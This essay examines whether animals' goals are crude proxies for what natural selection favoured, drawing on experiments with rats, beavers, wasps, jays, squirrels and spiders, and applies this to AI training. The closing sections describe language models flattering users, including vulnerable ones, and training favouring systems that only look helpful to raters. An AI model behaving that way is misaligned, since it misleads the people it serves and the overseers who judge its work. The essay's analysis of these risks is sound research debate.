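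Sterelny doubts that many animals have preferences about the outside world. He thinks that drives such as thirst are usually enough, because deception between parts of the same body has no benefit, so the signals between them are reliable. Spurrett replies that internal signals are limited too, and that an animal with a detailed picture of its surroundings would benefit from tracking the value of different outcomes. If Sterelny is right, most of the animals in this debate have no ends, crude or refined, of the sort that a planning AI system might have.

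Papineau finds the line between drives and preferences less clear, because even a basic drive can aim at something outside the body. His example is the male sex drive, which hormones switch on but which he thinks aims at fertilisation. The distinction between a drive's target and its switch is useful because it is also the distinction between an end and a trigger. But he identifies the target by asking what the behaviour is for, which assumes that the end matches the selection criterion. A male jewel beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle shows no sign of wanting fertilisation as such.

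### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists can test more directly whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. In an outcome devaluation test, they train an animal to work for something, make that thing unattractive, and see whether the animal still works for it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that they did not have to work for. They then paired one of the two foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to make that food unattractive. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food.

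Rats that had learned to dislike the food they used to work for pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats could not have learned then that it now brought something unpleasant. They must have learned separately that pressing produced this food and that the food was now unattractive, and then combined the two.

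Papineau explains the result by distinguishing two kinds of learning. In stimulus-response learning, an animal learns to perform an action whenever it meets a certain cue. In response-outcome learning, it also learns what the action produces, so it acts only when it wants that outcome. With stimulus-response learning, a rat trained with food to press a lever when a bell rings would press it whether or not it was hungry. With response-outcome learning, the rat would press only when hungry, and might respond to the same bell differently when thirsty.

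The effect can be specific to one action. In experiments with thirsty rats, different actions earned drinks with different flavours. When researchers paired one flavour with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it. Pairing a flavour with sugar had the opposite effect.

Adams and Dickinson's result shows that the rats pressed the lever as a means to something else, but it doesn't show what they ultimately wanted. They may have wanted the taste, the energy or relief from hunger. Each possibility would need its own test, such as one using a food with the same taste but no calories. Devaluation can rule out an end more easily than it can confirm one.

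A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret. In 1992 Balleine trained rats to press for an unfamiliar food when they were full, then tested them when they were hungry. Hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. The rats had to learn from experience that the food was worth more when they were hungry. An animal that acts for the sake of a result may therefore fail to respond to a change in the result's value because it has not discovered the change.

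Long training can also turn an action that began as a way to get food into a habit that continues when the animal no longer wants the food. In 1982 Adams reported that after the food was devalued, rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The heavily trained rats avoided the pellets when they got them, so they had learned that the food was now bad.

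Researchers dispute how general this effect is. In 1985 Colwill and Rescorla found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats trained on a single action became insensitive to devaluation, but rats trained just as long on two actions that earned different foods remained sensitive. Having to choose between results may keep an animal attentive to them. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not produce the expected habits in people. The amount of training alone evidently does not determine when a habit forms.

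A habit can look like a narrow goal, because a rat that presses a lever out of habit appears to press for the sake of pressing. But if pressing were its goal, the rat should also be willing to do other things to reach the lever, such as learning to open a door, which a habit alone gives no reason to expect.

Secondary reinforcement is closer to a crude end. Papineau describes an animal that always passes a certain landmark on its way to food. The animal comes to value passing the landmark, which is useless in itself, and will learn new behaviour that leads to it even if no food follows. But passing the landmark is not fully a final goal, because its attraction normally fades if food never follows again.

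Devaluation is hard to apply to a bird feeding chicks, because no simple treatment makes a fed chick unattractive without also changing the bird's condition or how it perceives the chick. Researchers therefore know more about why rats press levers than about why warblers feed cuckoos.

### Beavers and the sound of running water

Beavers build large dams, which makes them a more promising case than gulls or frogs. According to Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver*, the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson studied what makes them build by raising young beavers away from their parents. They built dams in running water, using the same techniques as adults, but built nothing in still or silent water. When he played the sound of water running over rocks through a loudspeaker, they built something over the loudspeaker, though usually not a dam.

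According to Britannica (2024), when Wilsson put loudspeakers in several parts of an enclosure, the beavers covered the ones that played water sounds. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* reports that they did so even on a dry concrete floor. In another test, the beavers covered a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, although they could see water escaping silently through a clear pipe elsewhere.

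Some writers on AI use these experiments to show how simple an animal's drives can be. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions in a footnote that beavers plug holes when they hear running water but "completely ignore visible leaks" that people have made silent. Such a beaver might well want quiet rather than deep water.

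Other observations do not fit that description. In experiments by Wilsson and by the French biologist P. B. Richard, beavers piled material near a loudspeaker only after a long time. When a pipe let water through their dam, they eventually plugged it with mud and sticks, even when the pipe's opening was several metres upstream and near the bottom, where it made no sound of running water. Beavers also often leave noisy spillways open when the water is high.

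The silent pipe is evidence against the idea that beavers want only to stop a noise, since plugging it made nothing quieter. The open spillways are evidence against it too, although a beaver might leave a spillway alone because the current is too strong to work in. Beavers may ignore a silent leak in a short test but plug it later, once the water level or the current has changed enough for them to notice.

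On the misidentification reading, a beaver wants its pond to stay deep and takes the sound of running water as strong evidence of a leak. This explains the loudspeaker and the pipe, but it doesn't so easily explain the dry concrete floor, where there was no pond to protect. On the routine reading, sound and flowing water can each trigger building, and the beaver need not represent a pond. This explains all three cases, but partly because it allows any number of triggers.

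A better test would separate the sound of running water from the water level. Researchers could keep the sound playing while they raised the water through a hidden inlet. As the level rose, a beaver that wanted deep water would have less reason to build, but one that wanted quiet would have just as much reason as before. Researchers could also give the beaver a lever that switched off the sound without affecting the pond. If it learned to use the lever and then left a real leak alone, that would be good evidence that it wanted quiet.

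### The digger wasp's repeated inspection

The female digger wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she goes inside for a moment, and comes back to pull it in. In the usual story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and goes in again, and she repeats this every time the experimenter moves it, as many as forty times. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story in several works.

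Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the test in 1879. Fabre saw one wasp repeat her visit forty times, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Most modern versions come from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. He left out an American wasp that did change her behaviour, although one of his sources described her in the same paragraph as Fabre's story.

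Later researchers repeated the test on several species, and Keijzer collected their results:

| Researcher | Wasps tested | What the wasps did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | *Sphex*, several colonies | Up to 40 repeats in some colonies, a few in another |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | One American *Sphex*, on three days | Dragged the prey in after 4 to 7 repeats |
| Gerard Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats |
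| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repeats |
| Jane Brockmann | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 broke off and dragged the prey in, 5 gave up searching |

The remaining four wasps in Brockmann's study failed to finish the test for other reasons. Of the 22 that completed the test or dragged the prey in early, 10 (45%) escaped the loop. Brockmann stopped after 15 moves, so we don't know how long the other 12 would have continued.

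The visit may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn around inside the burrow so they can come out head first and seize the prey. A wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn another way to turn. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the burrow. Prey can also go missing naturally. Teschner watched one wasp lose her caterpillar six times on a steep slope. On the seventh attempt, she held it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

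Keijzer concludes that the results never supported the simple story and that wasp behaviour is neither completely fixed nor completely variable. The results also provide little evidence about what a wasp is trying to achieve, because moving the cricket tests how readily she changes her method. If a wasp that goes back into her burrow fifteen times has a goal, it may be a sensible one, such as a well-stocked burrow, which she pursues by a rather inflexible method. She is therefore not an example of an animal pursuing a worthless goal with great skill.

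An experiment by Baerends and his wife is more relevant to the wasp's goal. *Ammophila adriaansei* maintains several burrows at once and inspects each one before bringing more food. The Baerendses used an artificial plaster nest to change how many caterpillars a burrow contained. How much food the wasps then brought depended on the size of the larva and how much food was left, and one inspection could affect their behaviour into the next day. We would expect this if a wasp aimed to give each larva enough food, but a routine in which the inspection sets the number of later deliveries would produce the same result.

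### Which animals provide evidence about ends

The gulls, jewel beetles and frogs are evidence only about detectors, since nobody has shown that they will find a new way to reach their trigger or keep pursuing it once they know what it is. The wasps are mainly evidence about means. Beavers give sound a lot of weight, but the silent pipes suggest that quiet is not their only aim.

It is still unclear whether reed warblers want to fill gapes or can't tell a cuckoo from their own young. They feed cuckoos flexibly and to their own great detriment, but no experiment has clearly separated the two explanations. Coots can tell their own chicks from others, which is some evidence against a simple desire to fill gapes, at least in that species.

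Squirrels do not settle the question either. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, squirrels hoard nuts because they want to hoard nuts, as instinctively as scratching an itch. But an animal following an inborn routine would bury the same nuts as one that wants to hoard. The source also reports that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, mostly because they seem to forget where they put them. This suggests poor memory but does not show what the squirrels wanted.

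The clearest evidence that a non-human animal acts for the sake of a result comes from rats, which stop working for a food they no longer want. But wanting food when hungry is not a crude goal, whereas wanting to feed a painted stick would be. Rats' heavily trained habits are crude, but in those cases the rat keeps acting after it has stopped wanting the result.

Humans are the best candidates for animals that flexibly pursue a proxy. Sweetness once went along with nutritious food, and people now plan, travel and pay for sweet things they know are unhealthy. Someone who chooses a drink with a calorie-free sweetener has not mistaken it for food, so better information would not remove the desire. This is much stronger evidence about an ultimate goal than any response to a dummy. But the desire for sweetness is only one among many, and knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat.

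## Whether more flexible animals have less crude goals

A person who orders a diet lemonade has far more ways of getting what she wants than a gull chick pecking at a striped rod, yet both respond to a cue for food where there is little or none. Two cases cannot show whether goals become less crude as animals become more flexible, and nobody has yet measured both flexibility and the crudeness of goals in the same pursuit across many species. But experimenters have studied a few animal planners closely enough to show what such a measurement would involve.

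### Portia's detours

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments on how these spiders hunt with brains that would fit on a pinhead. *Portia* often enters another spider's web and plucks the silk with its legs, trying one signal after another until the owner responds in a useful way.

In one experiment, each *Portia* stood on a tower from which it could see two boxes. One held lures made from prey spiders, and the other held pieces of leaf of about the same size. Water surrounded the apparatus, so the spider could reach the prey only by climbing down, walking away from it, and finding the start of the right walkway. After the spider left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes. 251 spiders chose the walkway that led to the prey box, and only 15 chose the other. Each spider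 had one trial and no training, so it could not have found the route by trial and error. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a similar test of 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, all of which chose the correct path more often than chance.

The sight of prey, or even a lure, sets off *Portia*'s hunt, but the hunt can end without an attack if the prey changes. In one experiment, spiders faced a lure for 30 seconds before a shutter hid it for 90 seconds. Fewer spiders leapt at the lure afterwards if its species or colour had changed, but turning it to face another way made no difference. Spiders were also less willing to finish a detour if one prey item had become two, though not if three had become six. *Portia* apparently remembers what it set out to catch and checks the prey against that memory.

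Unlike the experiments with gulls and beetles, this pursuit involves both a plan and a detector that people can fool. But a lure made from a real prey spider is a very good fake, and an animal that notices a change of colour after 90 seconds does not have an especially crude detector. Some other jumping spiders respond to much simpler objects. In *Innate Pattern Recognition and Categorization in a Jumping Spider*, spiders stalked abstract images of mosquitoes more often than images of things that were not prey, and almost every stalk ended in a pounce.

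If *Portia* planned a long detour to reach a picture like that, a crude trigger would be guiding sophisticated behavior. But the spider might still want food and mistake the picture for it. An experimenter could test this by letting the spider catch the picture and find nothing to eat, then seeing whether it planned another detour to the same picture.

### What jays do when caching never pays

Scrub-jays, which are members of the crow family, hide food and dig it up hours or months later. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known experiment in which scrub-jays had access to one of two compartments on each of six days. One compartment had food in the mornings and the other did not. On the sixth evening the birds could hide food in both for the first time, and they put more in the compartment where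 they had gone hungry.

Jays can also store food that they don't currently want. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers let jays eat their fill of one food before caching and of another before recovering their caches. At first the birds cached less of the food they had just eaten. On the second and third trials they switched to caching the food they would want later.

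Whether this is foresight is uncertain. When a jay recovers its food, it might remember what it hid and learn to repeat whatever turned out well. Such learning cannot explain the two-compartment experiment, because the birds cached only once, but a habit of spreading each food around might. Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which foresight and spreading would produce opposite patterns. Their Eurasian jays, nine in one version and eight in the other, matched neither pattern and cached about equally in all the compartments.

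*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) simulated 28 caching experiments. A model with hunger, memory and simple reward learning accounted for the results about as well as one that planned ahead. With the same number of birds as the original experiments, the learning model reproduced the main statistical results only about half the time. With ten times as many, the figure rose to 85 to 90%, which suggests that many of the original experiments were too small to give the same answer reliably.

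Which account is right matters little for comparing means with ends. A jay that learns from its recoveries and changes what it hides, and where, is using flexible means even if it never imagines a future meal.

Jays seem less flexible about whether to cache than about where. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) found that jays with no choice of where to cache kept hiding food even though caching never brought a reward. When jays could choose between two places and only one brought a reward, they quickly learned to use that one. Thom and Clayton describe separate drives to eat and to cache, with the caching drive relatively inflexible. In their experiment, jays hid about as many worms in a tray that came back after 7 minutes (5.2 on average) as in one that came back after 26 hours (5.0).

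Surplus food and somewhere to put it are apparently enough to make a jay cache, and it keeps caching even after repeated failure. People can therefore exploit a jay indefinitely by taking whatever it hides. Still, the jay, which has an excellent memory, seems to want more than to hide food for its own sake. De Kort and colleagues found that jays avoided a place where their food had disappeared, and a jay that wanted only to hide food would have no reason to care what happened to it afterwards.

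Jays may have an inborn urge to cache and a separate, learned preference about where. Or they may want food later, and lose almost nothing by hiding a surplus in a bad place when the alternative is to leave it lying in the cage. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by testing whether jays would learn a new task just to open a caching tray that always came back empty.

### Do squirrels lose most of their nuts?

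*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls squirrels "bad at hoarding nuts" and says they lose over 70%, but does not name the studies behind the figure. Field results vary widely. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* (2021) cites a 1989 article by Lucia Jacobs that put recovery by grey squirrels as high as 95%, and a 1994 article by Michael Steele and Peter Smallwood that put it as low as 26% in years with a heavy nut crop. Popular Science's *How squirrels actually find all their buried nuts* cites a 1980 urban study that estimated recovery at about 85%. A loss of over 70% is therefore possible, but it matches only the lowest of these recovery rates.

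Low recovery in good years may not even be a failure. Suppose a squirrel needs 800 buried nuts to get through the winter. If it buries 900 in a poor autumn and eats 800, it recovers 89%. If it buries 3,000 in a rich autumn and still eats 800, it recovers 27%, with no change in its memory and no risk of starving.

A missing nut has not always been forgotten, either. *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022) reports that thieves take many caches and that radio-tagged acorns moved several times after an animal, presumably a grey squirrel, first buried them. The original hole would be empty whether the owner had eaten the acorn, moved it or lost it to a neighbour.

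Jacobs and Liman (1991), in *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, tested memory more directly. They let eight hand-raised squirrels bury about ten hazelnuts each in an outdoor arena, then removed the nuts. Two to twelve days later, they put fresh nuts in each squirrel's own sites and in an equal number of sites that other squirrels had chosen. A squirrel could not have identified its own sites by smell alone. After a two-day delay, the squirrels dug up 2.7 nuts from their own sites for every nut from another squirrel's site, although the areas they searched held only 1.3 nuts in their own sites for every nut in another squirrel's. They preferred their own sites even when another squirrel's was closer.

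The squirrels would not cache food until they had eaten enough, so being full while food is still at hand seems to trigger the hoarding. They were at most two years old and had lived in cages with regular food, yet they often buried nuts and hamster chow. They evidently did not need to learn from a hungry winter that stores are useful. That fits either an inborn routine or an inborn desire to bury food.

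Squirrels vary how they store food. According to Robin and Jacobs, fox squirrels carry heavier nuts farther and group their caches by type of nut, which may help them remember where the nuts are. Grey squirrels turn their backs on nearby squirrels while burying food, and they hide their favourite nuts in the open, where there are more predators but fewer thieves. However, grey squirrels in England seemed to make such choices by fixed rules rather than by judging the danger at the time. Captive Siberian chipmunks, which are also in the squirrel family, switched from a single larder to scattered caches after losing a lot of food from it.

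Jays and squirrels are both skilled hoarders, and their hoarding starts in much the same way. Researchers have repeatedly changed what jays find when they return to their caches, but the squirrel studies mostly measure how many nuts the animals recover, so these results don't show which animal has the less crude goal.

### Brain size and cuckoo eggs

Comparing many species avoids relying on a few famous animals. In *Egg Rejection and Brain Size among Potential Hosts of the Common Cuckoo*, Aviles and Garamszegi (2007) found that European songbird species with larger brains for their body size rejected fewer eggs that looked nothing like their own. This held even after they allowed for shared ancestry and for differences in ecology and development. They had expected larger-brained species to reject more, reasoning that picking out a cuckoo egg takes brainpower.

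Rare contact with cuckoos does not easily explain this, because brain size was unrelated to how often cuckoos used a species as a host. It was also unrelated to how suitable a host the species was. The result is evidence against the assumption that a bigger brain makes a bird harder to fool.

We can infer much less about goals from this evidence. Relative brain size is a rough proxy for flexibility, and a bird that accepts an odd egg may have poor vision or may be avoiding the risk of rejecting one of its own. Neither brain size nor egg acceptance shows whether the bird wants living young or merely a full nest.

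In a preprint, *Host eyes, brains and their brood parasites*, Møller and Erritzøe predicted that parasites would exploit small-brained hosts more often, and they report that differences in brain size among species were consistent with this. This seems to point the other way, but it does not contradict the other study on egg rejection, because the prediction concerned how often cuckoos use a host, which depends on the cuckoo's choices as well as the host's defences. They also predicted that hosts with better-developed visual areas would suffer more parasitism, presumably because heavy parasitism had favoured better vision. A high rate of parasitism could therefore mean that a host detects parasitism poorly, or it could have led the host to evolve better detection.

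### What stands in the way of a fair comparison

The published record exaggerates how often animals misfire. If 30 of 100 behaviours misfire when someone alters the stimulus, and biologists write up 80% of the misfires but only 10% of the rest, readers will find 24 misfires and 7 successes. About 77% of the published behaviours will then look crude, when the true figure is 30%. If a clever animal's mistakes attract more attention than a dull one's, the record will also distort the relation between flexibility and crudeness.

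Animals can be flexible in one activity and not in another, so a single score for each species would hide these differences. Reed warblers, for example, judge eggs carefully but will feed almost any chick. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment on how far spiders' hunting skill carries over to a new problem. The experimenters put each spider on a small island in a tray of water, which it could try to leave by leaping or swimming. They chose at random which method would work, then used a scoop to make waves that carried the spider forward if it used that method and pushed it back if it used the other.

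Seven of the species, including two from the genus *Portia*, lure prey by trying out different signals. They tended to repeat a method that had worked and switch after one that had failed. Two related species that are not known to hunt this way showed no sign of learning to do this. The skill extended beyond hunting, but apparently only in spiders that already hunted by trial and error.

Even where a general ability exists, it leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained. In a study of 56 mice that Cross and colleagues cite, a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation across five learning tasks. A species can also fail a test because it sees poorly or doesn't want the reward. The psychologist Euan Macphail raised this objection to most reported differences in animal intelligence.

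The nine spider species also all belong to one subfamily, and the seven successful ones come from only three genera. The seven may have inherited their skill from a single ancestor, in which case they count as only one piece of evidence about how that skill evolved. A comparison of ten crow species with ten pigeon species would have the same problem, because a single ancient difference between crows and pigeons could produce the whole pattern.

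Flexibility is difficult to measure. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes a *Portia* that waits until a larger spider is busy wrapping an insect before it advances. The *Portia* might have worked out that this is the safest moment, or it might follow an inherited rule to move when the other spider is wrapping. Both would look the same until an experimenter created a situation in which following the rule was a mistake.

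There is no agreed measure of how crude an animal's goals are. If we count cues, a herring gull, which judges eggs by several, is more refined than a bird that migrates by day length alone. The gull is cruder if we count successful deceptions instead, because people can fool it with a giant dummy egg.

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would compare pairs of closely related species in which one is known to solve more unfamiliar problems than the other. Comparing species only within pairs would remove most of the difficulty with ancestry. For each pair, the researchers would pick an activity at random, such as feeding, mating or finding shelter, before knowing whether it misfires. They would publish every result.

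They would then measure three things within that activity. They would measure flexibility by blocking the animal's usual method and counting how often it found another. They would measure the detector by presenting a graded series of fakes. They would measure the end by letting the animal discover that the fake was worthless and recording how long it kept working for the fake. To rule out habit, they would also check whether the animal would learn a new task to get the fake.

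Each pair would then count once, for or against the claim that the more flexible species has the less crude goal. If flexibility and crudeness were unrelated, about half the pairs would support the claim. With 20 pairs, 15 or more would support it by chance only about 2% of the time.

But 20 pairs would be too few to support the claim that ends stay crude as capability grows. If that claim were true, there would be no relation between flexibility and crudeness, and a small study can easily miss a real relation. If the more flexible species had the less crude end in 70% of all pairs, a study of 20 pairs would find at least 15 such pairs only about 42% of the time. With 60 pairs and an equally strict test, the chance of detecting the relation would exceed 80%. Testing 60 pairs would be a very large programme, and for some activities, such as feeding chicks, researchers still lack a good way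 to show the animal that its target is worthless.

### Humans and the purposes of their desires

People are the only animals that can learn what their desires evolved for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that genes could tie pleasure to the taste of sugar far more easily than to a concept like nutrition, because our ancestors had to eat long before any of them could reason about diet. It adds that such proxies become less reliable guides to what they once stood for as intelligence and technology increase. On this view, greater flexibility widens the gap, for example by letting people use chemistry to make sweeteners without calories.

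Contraception is an even clearer case. People use their knowledge of reproduction to prevent it while still having sex. Someone who wanted sex only to have children would lose interest on learning that no child could result. Understanding the selection criterion did not make people adopt it as their goal.

People's use of contraception is good evidence that a proxy goal can persist through a great increase in capability, but poor evidence that a narrow goal can. People who use contraception may also want children, love the ones they have, and care about their work and friends. None of these goals is as narrow as a drive to feed a painted stick.

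*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that humans have failed by evolution's standard. It counts copies of human genes and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. It argues that individual motives don't matter so long as the total is high. It also argues that if intelligence usually led animals to abandon reproduction, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, and there are none. The essay concedes that this record is biased, because we wouldn't exist to observe it if our own ancestors had stopped reproducing.

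A reader replied to the essay that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to its total size. Suppose carriers of a gene have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but once everyone carries it, crowding cuts everyone's offspring by 20%. The gene will still spread to everyone, and the population will then shrink by 12% a generation (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). By this standard, someone who could raise six children but chooses to have one is not doing what selection favours, however many people there are in the world.

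The essay's author answers that the exact definition of success is irrelevant, because humans score well on any reasonable one. That is a fair answer to a prediction that intelligence leads to extinction, but it does not help with the question about goals. Another commenter, defending the essay, proposes total body mass as a measure of success and observes that only cattle beat humans on it, because people breed them for food. Since cattle do not owe their rank to their own goals, this measure cannot show how well an animal's goals match the selection criterion.

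Defenders of the essay also expect selection to correct low fertility, because people who want many children will leave more descendants. This could happen quickly. If a tenth of the population had twice as many children as the rest, and every child inherited its parents' preference, that group would make up 64% of the population after four generations. In reality, children inherit their parents' preferences much less reliably, and another commenter argues that culture now changes family size faster than genes can. Even if the correction happened, it would change the goals of later generations and would not show that people today have reproduction as a goal.

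Another defence is that selection gave people a fairly abstract goal, social status, even though they don't aim at reproduction. The test is whether people keep pursuing status when its outward signs change, and they generally do. Hunting skill, land, academic prizes and online followers have almost nothing in common that people can see or hear, but people recognise each as a source of status. No short list of sensory features could pick out all of them. If this defence is right, it would count against the idea that selection can produce only goals tied to simple sensations.

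The same example shows that an abstract goal can still be a proxy, since a person may put off having children for years to win a prestigious post. It is also unclear whether people want status itself or the help, safety and partners that come with it. Someone who buys fake followers to impress an employer is using them as a means, but someone who tells nobody and enjoys watching the number rise is closer to the gull with the giant egg, except that he knows the followers are fake.

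## How far natural selection resembles AI training

People's wish for status and their taste for sweet things both came from natural selection, though neither always helps them to have children. Getting from such cases to a prediction about AI takes five steps:

1. Natural selection favours whatever behaviour works, and an animal need not understand the selection criterion to behave that way.
2. The targets that selection gives animals are therefore usually proxies for the criterion.
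3. Proxies can come apart from the criterion in new conditions.
4. AI training selects in the same way, in the respects that matter.
5. Trained AI systems will therefore probably acquire proxies too.

The steps about animals are fairly secure, although some animals may follow routines without having any targets. The conclusion is modest because it leaves open whether the proxies will be crude and how far an AI's behaviour will depart from what its developers wanted.

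Most of the dispute is about whether AI training selects in the same way. Some simple algebra shows where the two processes are alike. Suppose that two inherited variants leave w₁ and w₂ offspring on average. In the simplest model, n generations change the ratio of their numbers as follows:

new ratio = old ratio × (w₁/w₂)ⁿ

One idealised form of reward training follows the same equation, where w₁ and w₂ are the average scores of two behaviours and the ratio is how often the system uses one compared with the other. If one behaviour scores 2% higher and the system starts out using it 1% of the time, the system will use it half the time after about 232 rounds.

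The equation includes how well each behaviour does, but not the motive behind it. If wanting to help people and wanting their praise lead to the same score, w₁/w₂ is 1, and training favours neither.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a hypothetical squirrel that wants only to pass on its genes, and stores nuts because it has worked out that it must survive the winter to mate in spring. Such a squirrel is possible in principle, but its brain would have to understand how winter, food and mating are connected. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive many winters before such a brain could have evolved. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more often, so the urge spread.

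The same reasoning explains why people crave sugar rather than nutrition itself. To produce a craving for nutrition, selection would have needed genes for a concept of health, genes for knowing which tastes go with healthy food, and genes connecting that knowledge to what people want. If each change were useless without the others and had a one-in-a-million chance of arising in a given animal, all three would arise together in about one animal in a billion billion. A link between sugar and pleasure might need only one change. A craving for nutrition could evolve much more easily if each change were useful by itself.

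They argue that gradient descent also tends to find "whatever mechanisms are easiest to cause immediately-more-useful behavior". Their main example is flattery. An engineer who could build a goal directly into an AI might give it the goal of improving the user's life, and the AI would then praise people only when it expected praise to help them. But training often rewarded flattery, and language models seem to have something like an urge to flatter, even when a user is at risk of psychosis.

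A model's tendency to flatter is only partly like the human taste for sugar. Sweetness became a poor guide to nutrition when people's surroundings changed. But if raters scored flattery highly, the model learned what training rewarded, and the fault was in the rewards. Flattering someone who is losing touch with reality is a closer parallel, if the raters would have given it a low score.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on shallow instincts. Even if training could produce only AIs with coherent long-term goals, the training data would not clearly distinguish being helpful from making people say that the AI is helpful. Suppose the two goals lead to the same reply in 98 of 100 conversations. In the other two, raters who cannot tell the difference may prefer the reply that only looks helpful, and training will then favour the wrong goal.

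Raters can mistakenly reward an AI system that only appears to have done well. Natural selection has no equivalent of this mistake, because an animal that only appears to reproduce leaves no descendants. In this respect, AI training is more likely than evolution to produce a bad target.

### Is learning within a lifetime a closer comparison?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that evolution is the wrong comparison. He is one of the main researchers behind shard theory, which AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, describes as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he compares human and AI learning at three levels:

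| What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity of the network's units |

Natural selection changes the genome, whereas gradient descent changes a model's parameters. On this view, evolution is more like a search for a good training program than like training itself.

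Most of what an animal learns is also lost when it dies. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities that would make existing methods of controlling AI fail.

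Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern people as separate training runs. A modern person who likes ice cream learned to like it in the modern environment, because eating it activated inborn reward circuits. This differs from the case that worries developers, in which a system trains in one environment and then behaves badly in another. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. He admits that this isn't easy, since the reward function is often a trained network itself and its makers don't know exactly which behaviour it rewards.

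In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that both evolved and learned. Each creature had one network that chose actions and another that evaluated its situation. Its genes fixed the evaluating network for life, while the acting network learned from the evaluations. A creature that inherited bad evaluations could learn to run towards predators and get better at it with practice. Selection never adjusts the learned behaviour directly in such a system, but a mistake in the inherited evaluations can still lead a capable learner to pursue a bad goal.

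Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, is not reassured by Pope's argument. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he replies that if modern people are fresh systems, a system's goals must depend heavily on the details of its data and training, which developers will keep changing as they build more capable systems. Pope answers that a system's goals could hardly come from anywhere else, and that programmers influence them through the data and training conditions.

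Mowshowitz also argues that human evolution must be at least some evidence. If people had turned out to care mostly about their genetic fitness, it would seem crazy to ignore that when thinking about AI, so the fact that they don't should count in the other direction. Pope thinks that the way evolution works made this outcome almost certain, whether or not AI training has the same problem.

The disagreement is about how likely people would be to have proxies if selection had no general tendency to produce them. Suppose someone is 50% confident that this tendency exists and assumes that people would certainly have proxies if it did. If peculiarities of evolution would have given people proxies 95% of the time anyway, learning that people have them raises that confidence only to 51%. If the figure were 20%, confidence would rise to 83%. Mowshowitz is right that human proxies are evidence for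 the tendency unless people were certain to have them without it, but the evidence may be weak.

Pope's objection applies better to learned human values than to inborn animal responses. The gull chicks that pecked at a striped rod had never seen a parent, so they had learned very little. Natural selection had shaped their response to ordinary bills, and researchers then tested it on an unusual object. This is much like training a system in one environment and testing it in another. However, a chick's peck is evidence only about how it detects a bill. Modern people are better evidence about goals, but they learned many of their desires in the conditions they live in now.

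Learning within a lifetime can also produce proxies, as when an animal comes to value a landmark on the way to food. Comparing AI training to lifetime learning instead of evolution therefore doesn't remove the problem. Pope claims only that lifetime learning is more informative than evolution, a standard he considers very low.

### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits. The brain has about 86 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each. Even if the whole genome were about the brain, it would hold at most one bit for every 14,000 connections. A genome therefore cannot list what an adult brain will contain and must rely on rules for how the brain grows and learns.

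This makes it hard for genes to attach a reward to a learned concept. Pope adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour reward circuits that made people value it. He compares the task to making a plane land at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage before take-off. Gradient descent, by contrast, can directly change how a network uses any concept it has, including concepts it learned in pretraining.

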